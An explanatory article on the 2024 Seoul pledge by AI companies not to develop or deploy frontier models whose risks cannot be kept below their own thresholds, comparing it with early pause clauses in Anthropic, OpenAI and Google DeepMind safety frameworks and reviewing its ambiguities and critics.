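# The Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy AI models whose risks cannot be mitigated

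## Company promises to pause before May 2024

The Seoul pledge is a promise by AI companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below a level they themselves have defined as intolerable. It is one sentence in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), eight numbered paragraphs that sixteen companies signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the preceding eight months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, had each published a policy with some kind of promise to stop work on a model if its safeguards became inadequate.

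### The vocabulary

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, the frontier models of 2023 would not qualify today.

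A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests such models for severe risks and responds to what it finds. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A typical framework consists largely of if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, control how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

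The "if" in a promise to pause is a threshold that each company sets for itself, the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as substantially helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A company can test for that in-house, but the probability that somebody will carry out an attack is much harder to estimate.

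A mitigation is anything that lowers a model's risk. Developers filter out misuse, limit who gets access, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. If a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen, a filter makes that help harder to get but does not remove the capability. Developers therefore commonly test a model before mitigation, to learn what it can do, and again afterwards, to judge the residual risk.

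Developing a model means training and improving it, and deploying it means putting it to use, though companies differ on which uses count. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines deployment as the ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) also applies its deployment rules to use inside the company. A model used only by a company's own engineers would therefore fall under Anthropic's deployment rules but outside OpenAI's definition. Under a definition like OpenAI's, a company could promise not to deploy a dangerous model and still use it internally.

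### The first conditional pause clauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of the three policies on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program was ASL-1. Anthropic classed its own Claude 2 as ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but give an attacker no real help beyond what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. "Catastrophic" here meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

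Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, chiefly security for the model weights, in place before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures in place before anyone used it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements. It worded this more mildly in the announcement, writing that the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if safeguards lagged. The commitment is explicit in the policy itself, which also includes a procedure for it.

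A test result would trigger the pause. Anthropic was to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power it would take to reach the same ability without any improvement in training methods). It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger a pause while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a pause could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be below that level. But in an October 2024 review, kept on its page of policy updates, the company conceded that its tests in one risk domain were not explicitly designed around the sixfold margin, and that it had no technique for predicting such margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

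If a test tripped and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. What happened next depended on the finding:

- If the test had been too conservative and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
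- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic had a separate rule for a model already on the market that turned out to be more capable than earlier tests had shown. The company would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies, but it did not expect to have to withdraw a model in most cases.

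The first of these ways out is the easiest to abuse, because it let Anthropic resume training after deciding that its own test was too strict. Such a decision could be made in good faith, since the tests were supposed to trigger early. Anthropic's board had to approve the amendment after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance, but no regulator or outside evaluator had to agree.

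Anthropic also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had attacked it with its safeguards on, for at least many dozens of hours per topic, and failed to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before release. During a pause, customers would keep access to the models they already had.

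The policy contained one narrow exception. Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state or another clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out justifying a model on the grounds that it added little to the risk from rivals' models. It measured danger against a baseline of search engines, textbooks and similar sources, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts this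 exception with the broader one in the policy's second version. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause altogether in February 2026.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 18 December 2023 with a promise that was structured differently. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the model's capacity to act autonomously. In the weapons category, a model was graded medium if it helped existing experts make a known threat, high if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to make one, and critical if it enabled anyone at all to do so. A model was also graded high if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or critical if that threat was dangerous enough.

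OpenAI gave each model two grades per category. For the pre-mitigation grade, it tested versions without safeguards, including some it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation grade, it tested the model with its safeguards on, so this grade measured the risk that remained. OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation grade of medium or below, and would further develop only models with a post-mitigation grade of high or below.

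If a model's risk stayed "high" despite every safeguard, OpenAI could not release it but could keep making it more capable internally. OpenAI had to stop development only if the risk stayed "critical". Anthropic's scheme had no similar intermediate level, because it required the security measures for a level to be in place before training at that level went ahead. OpenAI did promise to strengthen its security against theft by the time a model reached "high" risk before mitigation. For "critical" models, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks without explicit instruction.

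OpenAI was to act when it expected a model to reach high or critical risk, without waiting for the model to get there. It planned to test models throughout training and after every doubling of effective compute. Work could resume once mitigations had brought the risk grade back down, and OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might be enough mitigation for deployment. The only exception for development was work that made a model safer, which could continue even at critical risk. This version made no exception for the behaviour of competitors.

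OpenAI's document describes pausing as a last resort, though a "potentially necessary" one. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, with or without the group's participation, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also planned independent audits of its grades. It illustrated the process with two hypothetical models, one that reaches high risk in persuasion and one on course to reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. In both cases, the mitigations are sufficient and work continues. OpenAI did not work through a case in which mitigations fail, the only case in which keeping the promise would require much sacrifice. Both limits stayed in place for a while, and OpenAI (2025) restated them as current policy in an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

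Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path. The first version listed seven, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Another was the ability to substantially speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Google aimed to run "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, again with a margin so that the warning would come before a model reached one of these levels.

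If a model triggered these warnings before suitable mitigations were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise set of early warning tests. This alternative makes the promise weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, since Google could respond to a warning by running more precise tests and continuing its work. Google did commit not to let a model reach a critical level without appropriate security, and not to deploy one at that level without appropriate deployment mitigations. It could presumably resume paused work once those were in place.

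But Google had not yet settled what "appropriate" meant. It listed grades of security and of deployment safeguards but left matching them to the critical levels for future work. The strictest grade of deployment safeguard would give high confidence that nobody could access a dangerous capability, but Google acknowledged that the technical means to achieve this were still an open research problem. Google named no exception for emergencies or for competitors, and its terms were loose enough that it hardly needed one. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the company's announcement, called the framework exploratory and the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models". It also said that a mitigation plan should weigh the overall balance of benefits and risks. Google aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

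The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) had signed by February 2025, when MLex (2025) reported on the list.

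## What the Seoul pledge says and how it differs from a promise to pause

The pledge is the last sentence of paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. It applies "in the extreme", when "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". In that case, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the only place in the eight paragraphs where companies promise to give up a model.

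The sentence's requirements depend on the surrounding text, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published on 21 May 2024. In a preamble, the companies commit to developing and deploying their frontier models responsibly, "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", and to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Eight paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes: effective risk management (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

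Under paragraph I, signatories assess the risks of each model throughout its lifecycle, taking into account what it can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also monitor how close each model is to a threshold and check whether it has crossed one. Under paragraph III, they explain how they will find and apply mitigations.

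In paragraph IV, before the pledge itself, the signatories promise to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. Those processes must allow further development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

### The pledge phrase by phrase

"In the extreme" probably describes the case where no safeguard reduces the risk enough. A company could try to read it as an extra condition, so that the pledge would apply only if crossing a threshold also created some extraordinary danger. But paragraph II already sets the thresholds at the point where risk becomes intolerable, and the commitments define no higher level. The phrase does suggest that the drafters expected the pledge to apply rarely.

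"Commit" is stronger than the "intend to follow" at the start of the paragraph. A company that publishes a process and later changes its mind may still have intended to follow it at the time, but it has no such defence if it committed to do something. The pledge is therefore a promise about conduct, while the two sentences before it are promises about what a company's processes will contain. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the pledge as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. Paragraph VI adds a promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V, so breaking the pledge would also break paragraph VI. All of these promises are voluntary, and Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, on the day of the announcement, that the agreement had no legal weight.

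The promise not to "develop or deploy" covers both activities, but it is less clear whether the two bans always apply together. A model might be dangerous if released but not if the company kept it in-house. Keeping it in-house limits access, which is a mitigation. If that keeps the risk below the threshold, the company may continue to develop the model as long as it does not release it. The ban on development then matters only for a model that is too dangerous even unreleased, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm while acting autonomously.

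This reading fits earlier guidance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible company practices written for the first AI safety summit, distinguishes models that are dangerous merely to possess from models that pose significant risk only when deployed on a large scale or irreversibly. The reading also fits the second version of OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" ones.

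Only half of the signatories with published safety policies have put both parts of the pledge into them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one, all of them signatories. Six had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. Meta's wording is the closest to the pledge. Its policy states that if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated, we will stop development".

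*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Amazon's policy promised several times not to deploy a model without appropriate safeguards but never promised to pause development. Some passages covered only public deployment, so it was unclear whether Amazon could use such a model internally. The Seoul commitments do not define "deploy", so a signatory can choose a narrow definition without contradicting them.

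In the pledge, "a model or system" covers only frontier models and systems, and the frontier moves as models improve. A signatory well behind its rivals could therefore argue that the pledge does not apply to a new model that crosses the signatory's own threshold, because the model does not match the most advanced ones, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

The words "at all" in the pledge rule out half measures, such as a small release to selected customers while the risk is still too high. They allow a restricted release that brings the risk below the threshold, because then the mitigation has worked. They limit how much a company may do with the model, but they do not make the ban permanent.

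"Cannot be applied" is the most ambiguous part of the sentence. It could mean that:

- no known safeguard would reduce the risk enough;
- a good enough safeguard exists, but the company considers it too expensive or too damaging to the product; or
- the safeguard will work when it is finished, but the model is ready first.

The more situations "cannot" covers, the stricter the pledge is. If "cannot" means only that mitigation is impossible, the pledge does not cover a company that is unwilling to pay for an effective safeguard. That company is still not free to release the model, because its processes must let it proceed only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below the threshold, and a safeguard it has not applied does not reduce risk. The reading therefore mostly determines whether the company is stopped by a firm commitment or only by a published process it intends to follow.

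Other industries explicitly account for the cost of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a common arrangement with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Seoul thresholds resemble the upper limit because they mark the point where risk becomes intolerable, so a company could not justify proceeding without safeguards by saying they were too expensive.

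Each company chooses its own thresholds. Under Paragraph II, it should seek input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters, but only "as appropriate". The thresholds should also be consistent with international agreements that this government has joined, and the company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Two companies could do all of this and still set very different limits. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

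That freedom leaves the pledge unclear for companies that use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A company with a risk threshold can judge whether risks are "below the thresholds" by estimating the likelihood of harm with safeguards in place and comparing the result with its limit. A misuse filter leaves the model's capabilities in place, so a company with a capability threshold needs another standard for deciding when it has adequately mitigated the risk, which the Seoul commitments do not provide.

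Most companies have chosen capability thresholds anyway, with good reason, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A signatory that did this would at least have a stated level of acceptable risk against which to judge its safeguards. Without one, "below the thresholds" just means that the company thinks its safeguards are good enough.

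### The sentence before the pledge

Under the preceding sentence, the company itself judges the residual risk ("they assess") and does so in advance ("would stay"). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly require either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The evidence often includes red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

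The two sentences differ on what a company should do if it does not know whether its safeguards work. One says that companies will proceed "only if they assess" that the risk is low enough, so a company in doubt should stop. The pledge applies only if mitigations "cannot" keep the risk down, and a company in doubt could argue that nobody has established that. Paragraph IV as a whole favours stopping when in doubt, but the instruction to do so is in the part about processes that companies intend to follow. The part with the verb "commit" does not settle whether a company in doubt must stop.

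### What the text omits

Several things that one would expect in a contract or a regulation are missing:

- There is no standard of proof. A company could require near certainty that its safeguards work or settle for a better-than-even chance.
- There is no judge. Paragraph VIII asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing their risks and their adherence to their frameworks, but with the words "if at all", so a company may answer that they are not involved.
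- There is no duration. A ban could last a week or for good.
- There is no condition for resuming. The word "if" implies that the ban ends once a sufficient mitigation exists, but no step is set out for establishing this or for informing anyone.
- There is no rule on withdrawing released models. "Deploy" might cover continuing to offer a model that is already on the market, or only launching a new one.
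- There is no mention of competitors. A signatory cannot cite a rival's model as an excuse, and it gets no relief if a rival carries on.

The pledge does not mention withdrawing models, which matters most for companies that publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, restated the institute's commitment to open-source language models in the UK government press release that announced the Seoul commitments. The pledge can affect such a model only before its release. For models kept on a company's own servers, UK government guidance from 2023 suggested that the company prepare to reduce access if a model reached a threshold without the agreed safeguards, and warn customers in advance that this could happen.

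Outsiders might not learn that a company had acted on the pledge. Paragraph VII promises public transparency about how signatories implement the commitments, but it exempts information whose release would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. A company that abandoned a dangerous model could plausibly claim either exemption. The pledge says it should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate".

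### Banning development before a model exists

A ban on development is harder to apply than a ban on release because a company cannot test a model before training it. Paragraph I always requires a risk assessment before deployment, but requires one before and during training only "as appropriate", which the company decides. A company that first tests for dangerous capabilities after training may find that it has already developed a model it pledged not to develop.

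The ban can still work if the company forecasts a model's dangerous capabilities before training it. The UK government's 2023 guidance suggested testing earlier or similar models to see how these capabilities grow with size. If the forecast is worrying, the company could decide not to start training. It could also test the model at set points during training and stop partway. By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each made plans to do this. The UK guidance recommended a safety margin like those Anthropic and Google used.

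If the company finds out only at the end of development that a model's risks cannot be mitigated, the ban can apply to what it does next. The pledge's preceding sentence refers to processes to "further develop" models, and a finished model can undergo more training or serve as the basis for a successor. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal on which Anthropic modelled its first policy, covers the similar case of a developer whose model is too dangerous for its security. It recommends that the developer protect the weights as well as it can and not develop more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

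Paragraph II makes late testing somewhat harder to defend. It requires signatories to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, and a company probably couldn't do that for a model in training without testing it. But the paragraph sets no schedule for testing. A signatory that tests late can still comply with paragraph I if it judges earlier testing inappropriate, and the ban on development is then unlikely to stop that model.

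### Whether a signatory may drop the pledge

Under the preamble, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. A company that changes its approach agrees to say so publicly and give its reasons.

On a permissive reading, this lets a signatory drop the pledge. The pledge is in paragraph IV, so it is one of the approaches detailed in paragraphs I to VIII. The company must still meet the outcomes, but the first outcome requires only that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. If a company concluded that a flat ban was a poor way to manage risk, it could replace the ban with something else, publish its reasons and still comply.

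On a narrow reading, a signatory may revise the thresholds, tests and safeguards it uses to meet the pledge as researchers learn more, but it must still meet the pledge. "Evolve" would be a strange word for abandoning a promise. The preamble also gives only the state of the science as a ground for change, which would not cover pressure from competitors. And the promise in paragraph VI to adhere to paragraphs I to V would make little sense if a company could delete any of them.

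In the press release of 21 May, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", which fits the narrow reading. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised in the same release the flexibility to change "as the landscape evolves", which fits a broader reading if the landscape includes competitors' behaviour.

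The wording supports the permissive reading, since the words in parentheses cover all eight paragraphs and make no exception for the pledge. But that reading would let a company drop every specific promise in the document and keep only three very general outcomes, which would make the eight paragraphs of detail pointless. A middle position seems more plausible, in which a signatory may revise even the pledge if it has learned something about the risks or the safeguards that justifies the change, but the preamble does not excuse dropping it on the grounds that rivals have not made the same promise. No court or committee has the job of deciding which reading is right. Under both readings a signatory must give its reasons publicly, so dropping the pledge silently would break the commitments.

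### How officials and reporters paraphrased it

Many people will have read only a summary of the pledge, and some summaries describe a different promise. The body of the UK government's press release accurately states that the companies will not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds. The bullet points at the top omit the thresholds and state only that the companies will not do so "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", so a reader cannot tell what "sufficiently" means.

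In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". He describes a pause that ends once the companies can make the models safe. That is a reasonable inference from the word "if" in the pledge, but the pledge itself does not say when a halt would end.

A day later, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, left out more of the pledge when she described thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Her wording omits the ban on development and rules out releasing any model that crosses a threshold, whether or not its risks can be mitigated. Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* also mentioned only deployment, but it kept the condition that the companies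 cannot hold the risks under their limits.

Sloan, writing in Fortune, described a "kill switch", a policy of halting development of models that had passed certain risk thresholds. This description also omits the condition about mitigations, although the article later quotes the sentence itself. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024) used the same image but kept both bans and the condition. The image is misleading because a kill switch turns off something that is running, and the pledge has no rule for withdrawing a model already in use.

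Euronews reported that companies would pause models "if the risks could not be reduced". Almost any safeguard reduces a risk somewhat, so this is much weaker than the pledge, which requires the risk to fall below a threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* wrongly referred to "specific agreed-upon thresholds". The companies agreed to have thresholds and to take input on them, but not to use the same ones.

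### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company sets its threshold at a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will lead to a defined catastrophe, such as an attack that kills at least a thousand people. It estimates that the chance would be 1 in 100 without safeguards.

If the company's safeguards remove 80% of the risk, the remaining risk is 1 in 500, twice the threshold. If the company has no better safeguards, the pledge forbids it to proceed. If the safeguards remove 95% of the risk, the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, so the company may proceed.

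In general, if *R* is the risk without safeguards, *e* the share that the safeguards remove and *T* the threshold, the company may proceed only if *R* × (1 − *e*) is less than *T*. Here, the safeguards must remove more than 90% of the risk. Removing exactly 90% would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, which equals the threshold, and the pledge requires risks to stay below it.

The paraphrases would lead to different conclusions. If "beyond" a threshold in Donelan's version refers to the risk before mitigation, the company could not release the model even with the better safeguards. Under the Euronews version, it could release the model even with the weaker safeguards, because they reduce the risk.

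Both results also depend on the estimate of 1 in 100. If the true figure is 1 in 50, the safeguards that remove 95% leave 1 in 1,000, and the company should have stopped. If the company instead persuades itself that the figure is 1 in 250, the safeguards that remove 80% leave 1 in 1,250, and it may proceed. An error of a factor of two or three can therefore reverse the answer, and Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates in this field highly unreliable. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The lack of a standard of proof and of a judge would matter most in making these estimates.

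Industries with better data do use numbers like these. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk that a plant will kill a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

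The threshold in the example also applies to each model separately. If ten models each carry an independent risk of 1 in 2,000 per year, their combined risk is about 1 in 200 per year. This is five times the threshold, although each model is below it.

### The same model under a conditional pause clause

The simplest kind of conditional pause clause depends on whether the company has put certain named safeguards in place, not on how much risk remains. Suppose the company in the example has promised to pause unless it has two safeguards: a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and security strong enough to keep criminal groups from stealing the model's weights.

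The company might finish both safeguards on time and then discover that skilled users can get around the filter, so the two together remove only 80% of the risk. It may carry on under the pause clause, because it has done everything on the list, but not under the pledge, because the remaining risk is 1 in 500.

Or the filter might be late, and until it is ready the company offers the model only to a few dozen vetted laboratories and checks everything they do with it. Together with the company's security, these measures remove 95% of the risk, leaving a risk of 1 in 2,000. The pledge allows the company to proceed at that level of risk, but the pause clause requires it to wait for the filter.

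The pledge is therefore stricter when the named safeguards turn out to be weak, while the pause clause is stricter when the company has found an effective substitute. The UK government's 2023 guidance advised companies to commit in advance to specific mitigations and then assess the remaining risk, since the agreed measures "may prove insufficient". It also advised them to prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold without the agreed measures in place. A company that followed all of this advice would have to pass two tests, one of whether the agreed measures were in place and one of the remaining risk. The Seoul commitments include only the test of remaining risk. Under Paragraph III, companies explain how they will identify mitigations but need not name any in advance.

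Koessler and colleagues argue that leaving the choice of safeguards open avoids locking in premature measures while the technology is changing quickly. But outsiders can check a list of required safeguards much more easily than a probability. An auditor can find out whether a company has installed a filter, but would struggle to show that the remaining risk is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 2,000. The UK guidance recommended defining thresholds by specific observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Named safeguards come closer to that ideal than estimates of residual risk do.

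Actual policies mix the two approaches. Anthropic's 2023 policy named its security measures but also made release depend on a result, since expert attacks had to fail first. OpenAI's 2023 policy is the closest in form to the pledge because it grades risk after mitigation. Anthropic moved in the same direction in October 2024 with the second version of its policy. If it could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were in place. Under a rule like that, the company with the late filter could probably continue with its vetted laboratories.

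The two kinds of promise also differ in how they end. METR describes a pause that lasts until protective measures have improved enough. For some hypothetical capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, the necessary science might take a long time, and METR suggested that a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic presented its pause as an incentive, because solving the safety problem would allow further scaling. A signatory of the Seoul commitments has much the same incentive, since the pledge stops applying once a good enough mitigation exists. But the pledge doesn't specify when a signatory may resume, so each company would have to decide that itself.

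The pledge also differs in making no exception for what rival developers do. METR suggested in 2023 that companies write such an exception into their policies, for the case in which other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptable risks and all other ways of preventing those risks have failed. A company using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe. Several signatories of the pledge later put an exception of this kind into their own frameworks.

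The table compares the pledge with the pause clause in the 2023 policy of Anthropic, the most detailed of the early ones.

| | Seoul pledge (May 2024) | Anthropic's pause clause (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mitigations cannot keep a model's risks below the company's own thresholds | Anthropic's ability to build models gets ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level, for instance when a warning test trips and the next level's containment measures are not ready |
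| Required safeguards | Any, provided that the remaining risk is below the threshold | Those listed for the model's safety level, plus successful expert red-teaming before an ASL-3 model is deployed |
| What stops | Development and deployment of the model; no rule on withdrawing released models | Training of more capable models, deployment of new ones, or both; customers keep the models they already have |
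| Duration | Not stated | Until the required measures are in place, or until Anthropic finds that its test was too strict and amends the policy |
| Exceptions | None stated, but approaches "may evolve" if the company gives public reasons | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project, in consultation with government authorities |
| Judge | None named; the preceding sentence leaves the assessment to the company | Anthropic, with board approval for changes to the policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

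## Why critics doubted in 2024 that the pledge would bind

Most critics of the pledge in 2024 doubted that it would ever force a company to stop developing or deploying a model, though they did not object to its terms. Each company set its own threshold, ran its own tests and judged its own safeguards, and nobody could punish a company that broke the pledge.

### Thresholds set out of reach

A company that chooses its own risk threshold can set it above the risk of any model it expects to build. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "problematic" that companies determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that she wanted institutions to set the limits on behalf of the people affected. Sloan complained in Fortune that the agreement defined no specific thresholds.

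In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Stein-Perlman (2024) checked which companies already complied with each paragraph of the pledge. He warned that such a check shows whether a company has thresholds, but not whether they are in the right place. He thought people might not notice if a company wrote a "basically meaningless" policy.

Defenders could point to paragraph II, under which companies should take outside input on their thresholds, including from their home governments. At the end of the summit, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and the UK government said proposals would be ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. A company whose limit was far looser than one its own government had endorsed would be under pressure to justify the difference.

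That reply depends on governments producing the thresholds. China, where the signatory Zhipu.ai is based, did not join the governments' statement. In January 2025, a month before the French summit, the non-profit Future Society and its partners were still calling for concrete thresholds to supplement the companies' promises (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Paragraph II also does not require a company that asks for advice to follow it.

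Even a company acting in good faith could set its threshold in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that it was unclear whether the capability thresholds companies had set would keep risk at an acceptable level. A capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. Companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too lax, or it can be too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. A company that never estimates likelihood may also unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from autonomous models.

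Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold. A company would map the ways a model could cause harm and use that map to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. The map would also help the company identify safeguards to bring the risk back down.

Choosing the risk threshold is a value judgement, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it. In other industries, limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company setting its own threshold could therefore choose between precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

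An AI company could also loosen its limit by dividing up the risk and applying the limit to each part. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. If a company applied one limit to each of ten kinds of attack, it could accept up to roughly ten times as much risk as if that limit covered all ten combined.

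A threshold can also drift upwards if it limits only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a company allows each new model to raise the existing risk by 10%, and counts earlier models as part of that risk. After ten such models, the risk is 2.6 times its starting level, although the company has never broken its rule. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and advise against using other available models as the only baseline.

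They also recommend a margin of safety, so that companies act when a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. These recommendations would make thresholds harder to evade, but the Seoul commitments do not oblige signatories to follow them.

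### Companies marking their own homework

The pledge lets each company judge whether its own safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and a company that has spent heavily on a model will want to conclude that they have. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the technology company Luminance, said that companies with "skin in the game" cannot be expected to mark their own homework.

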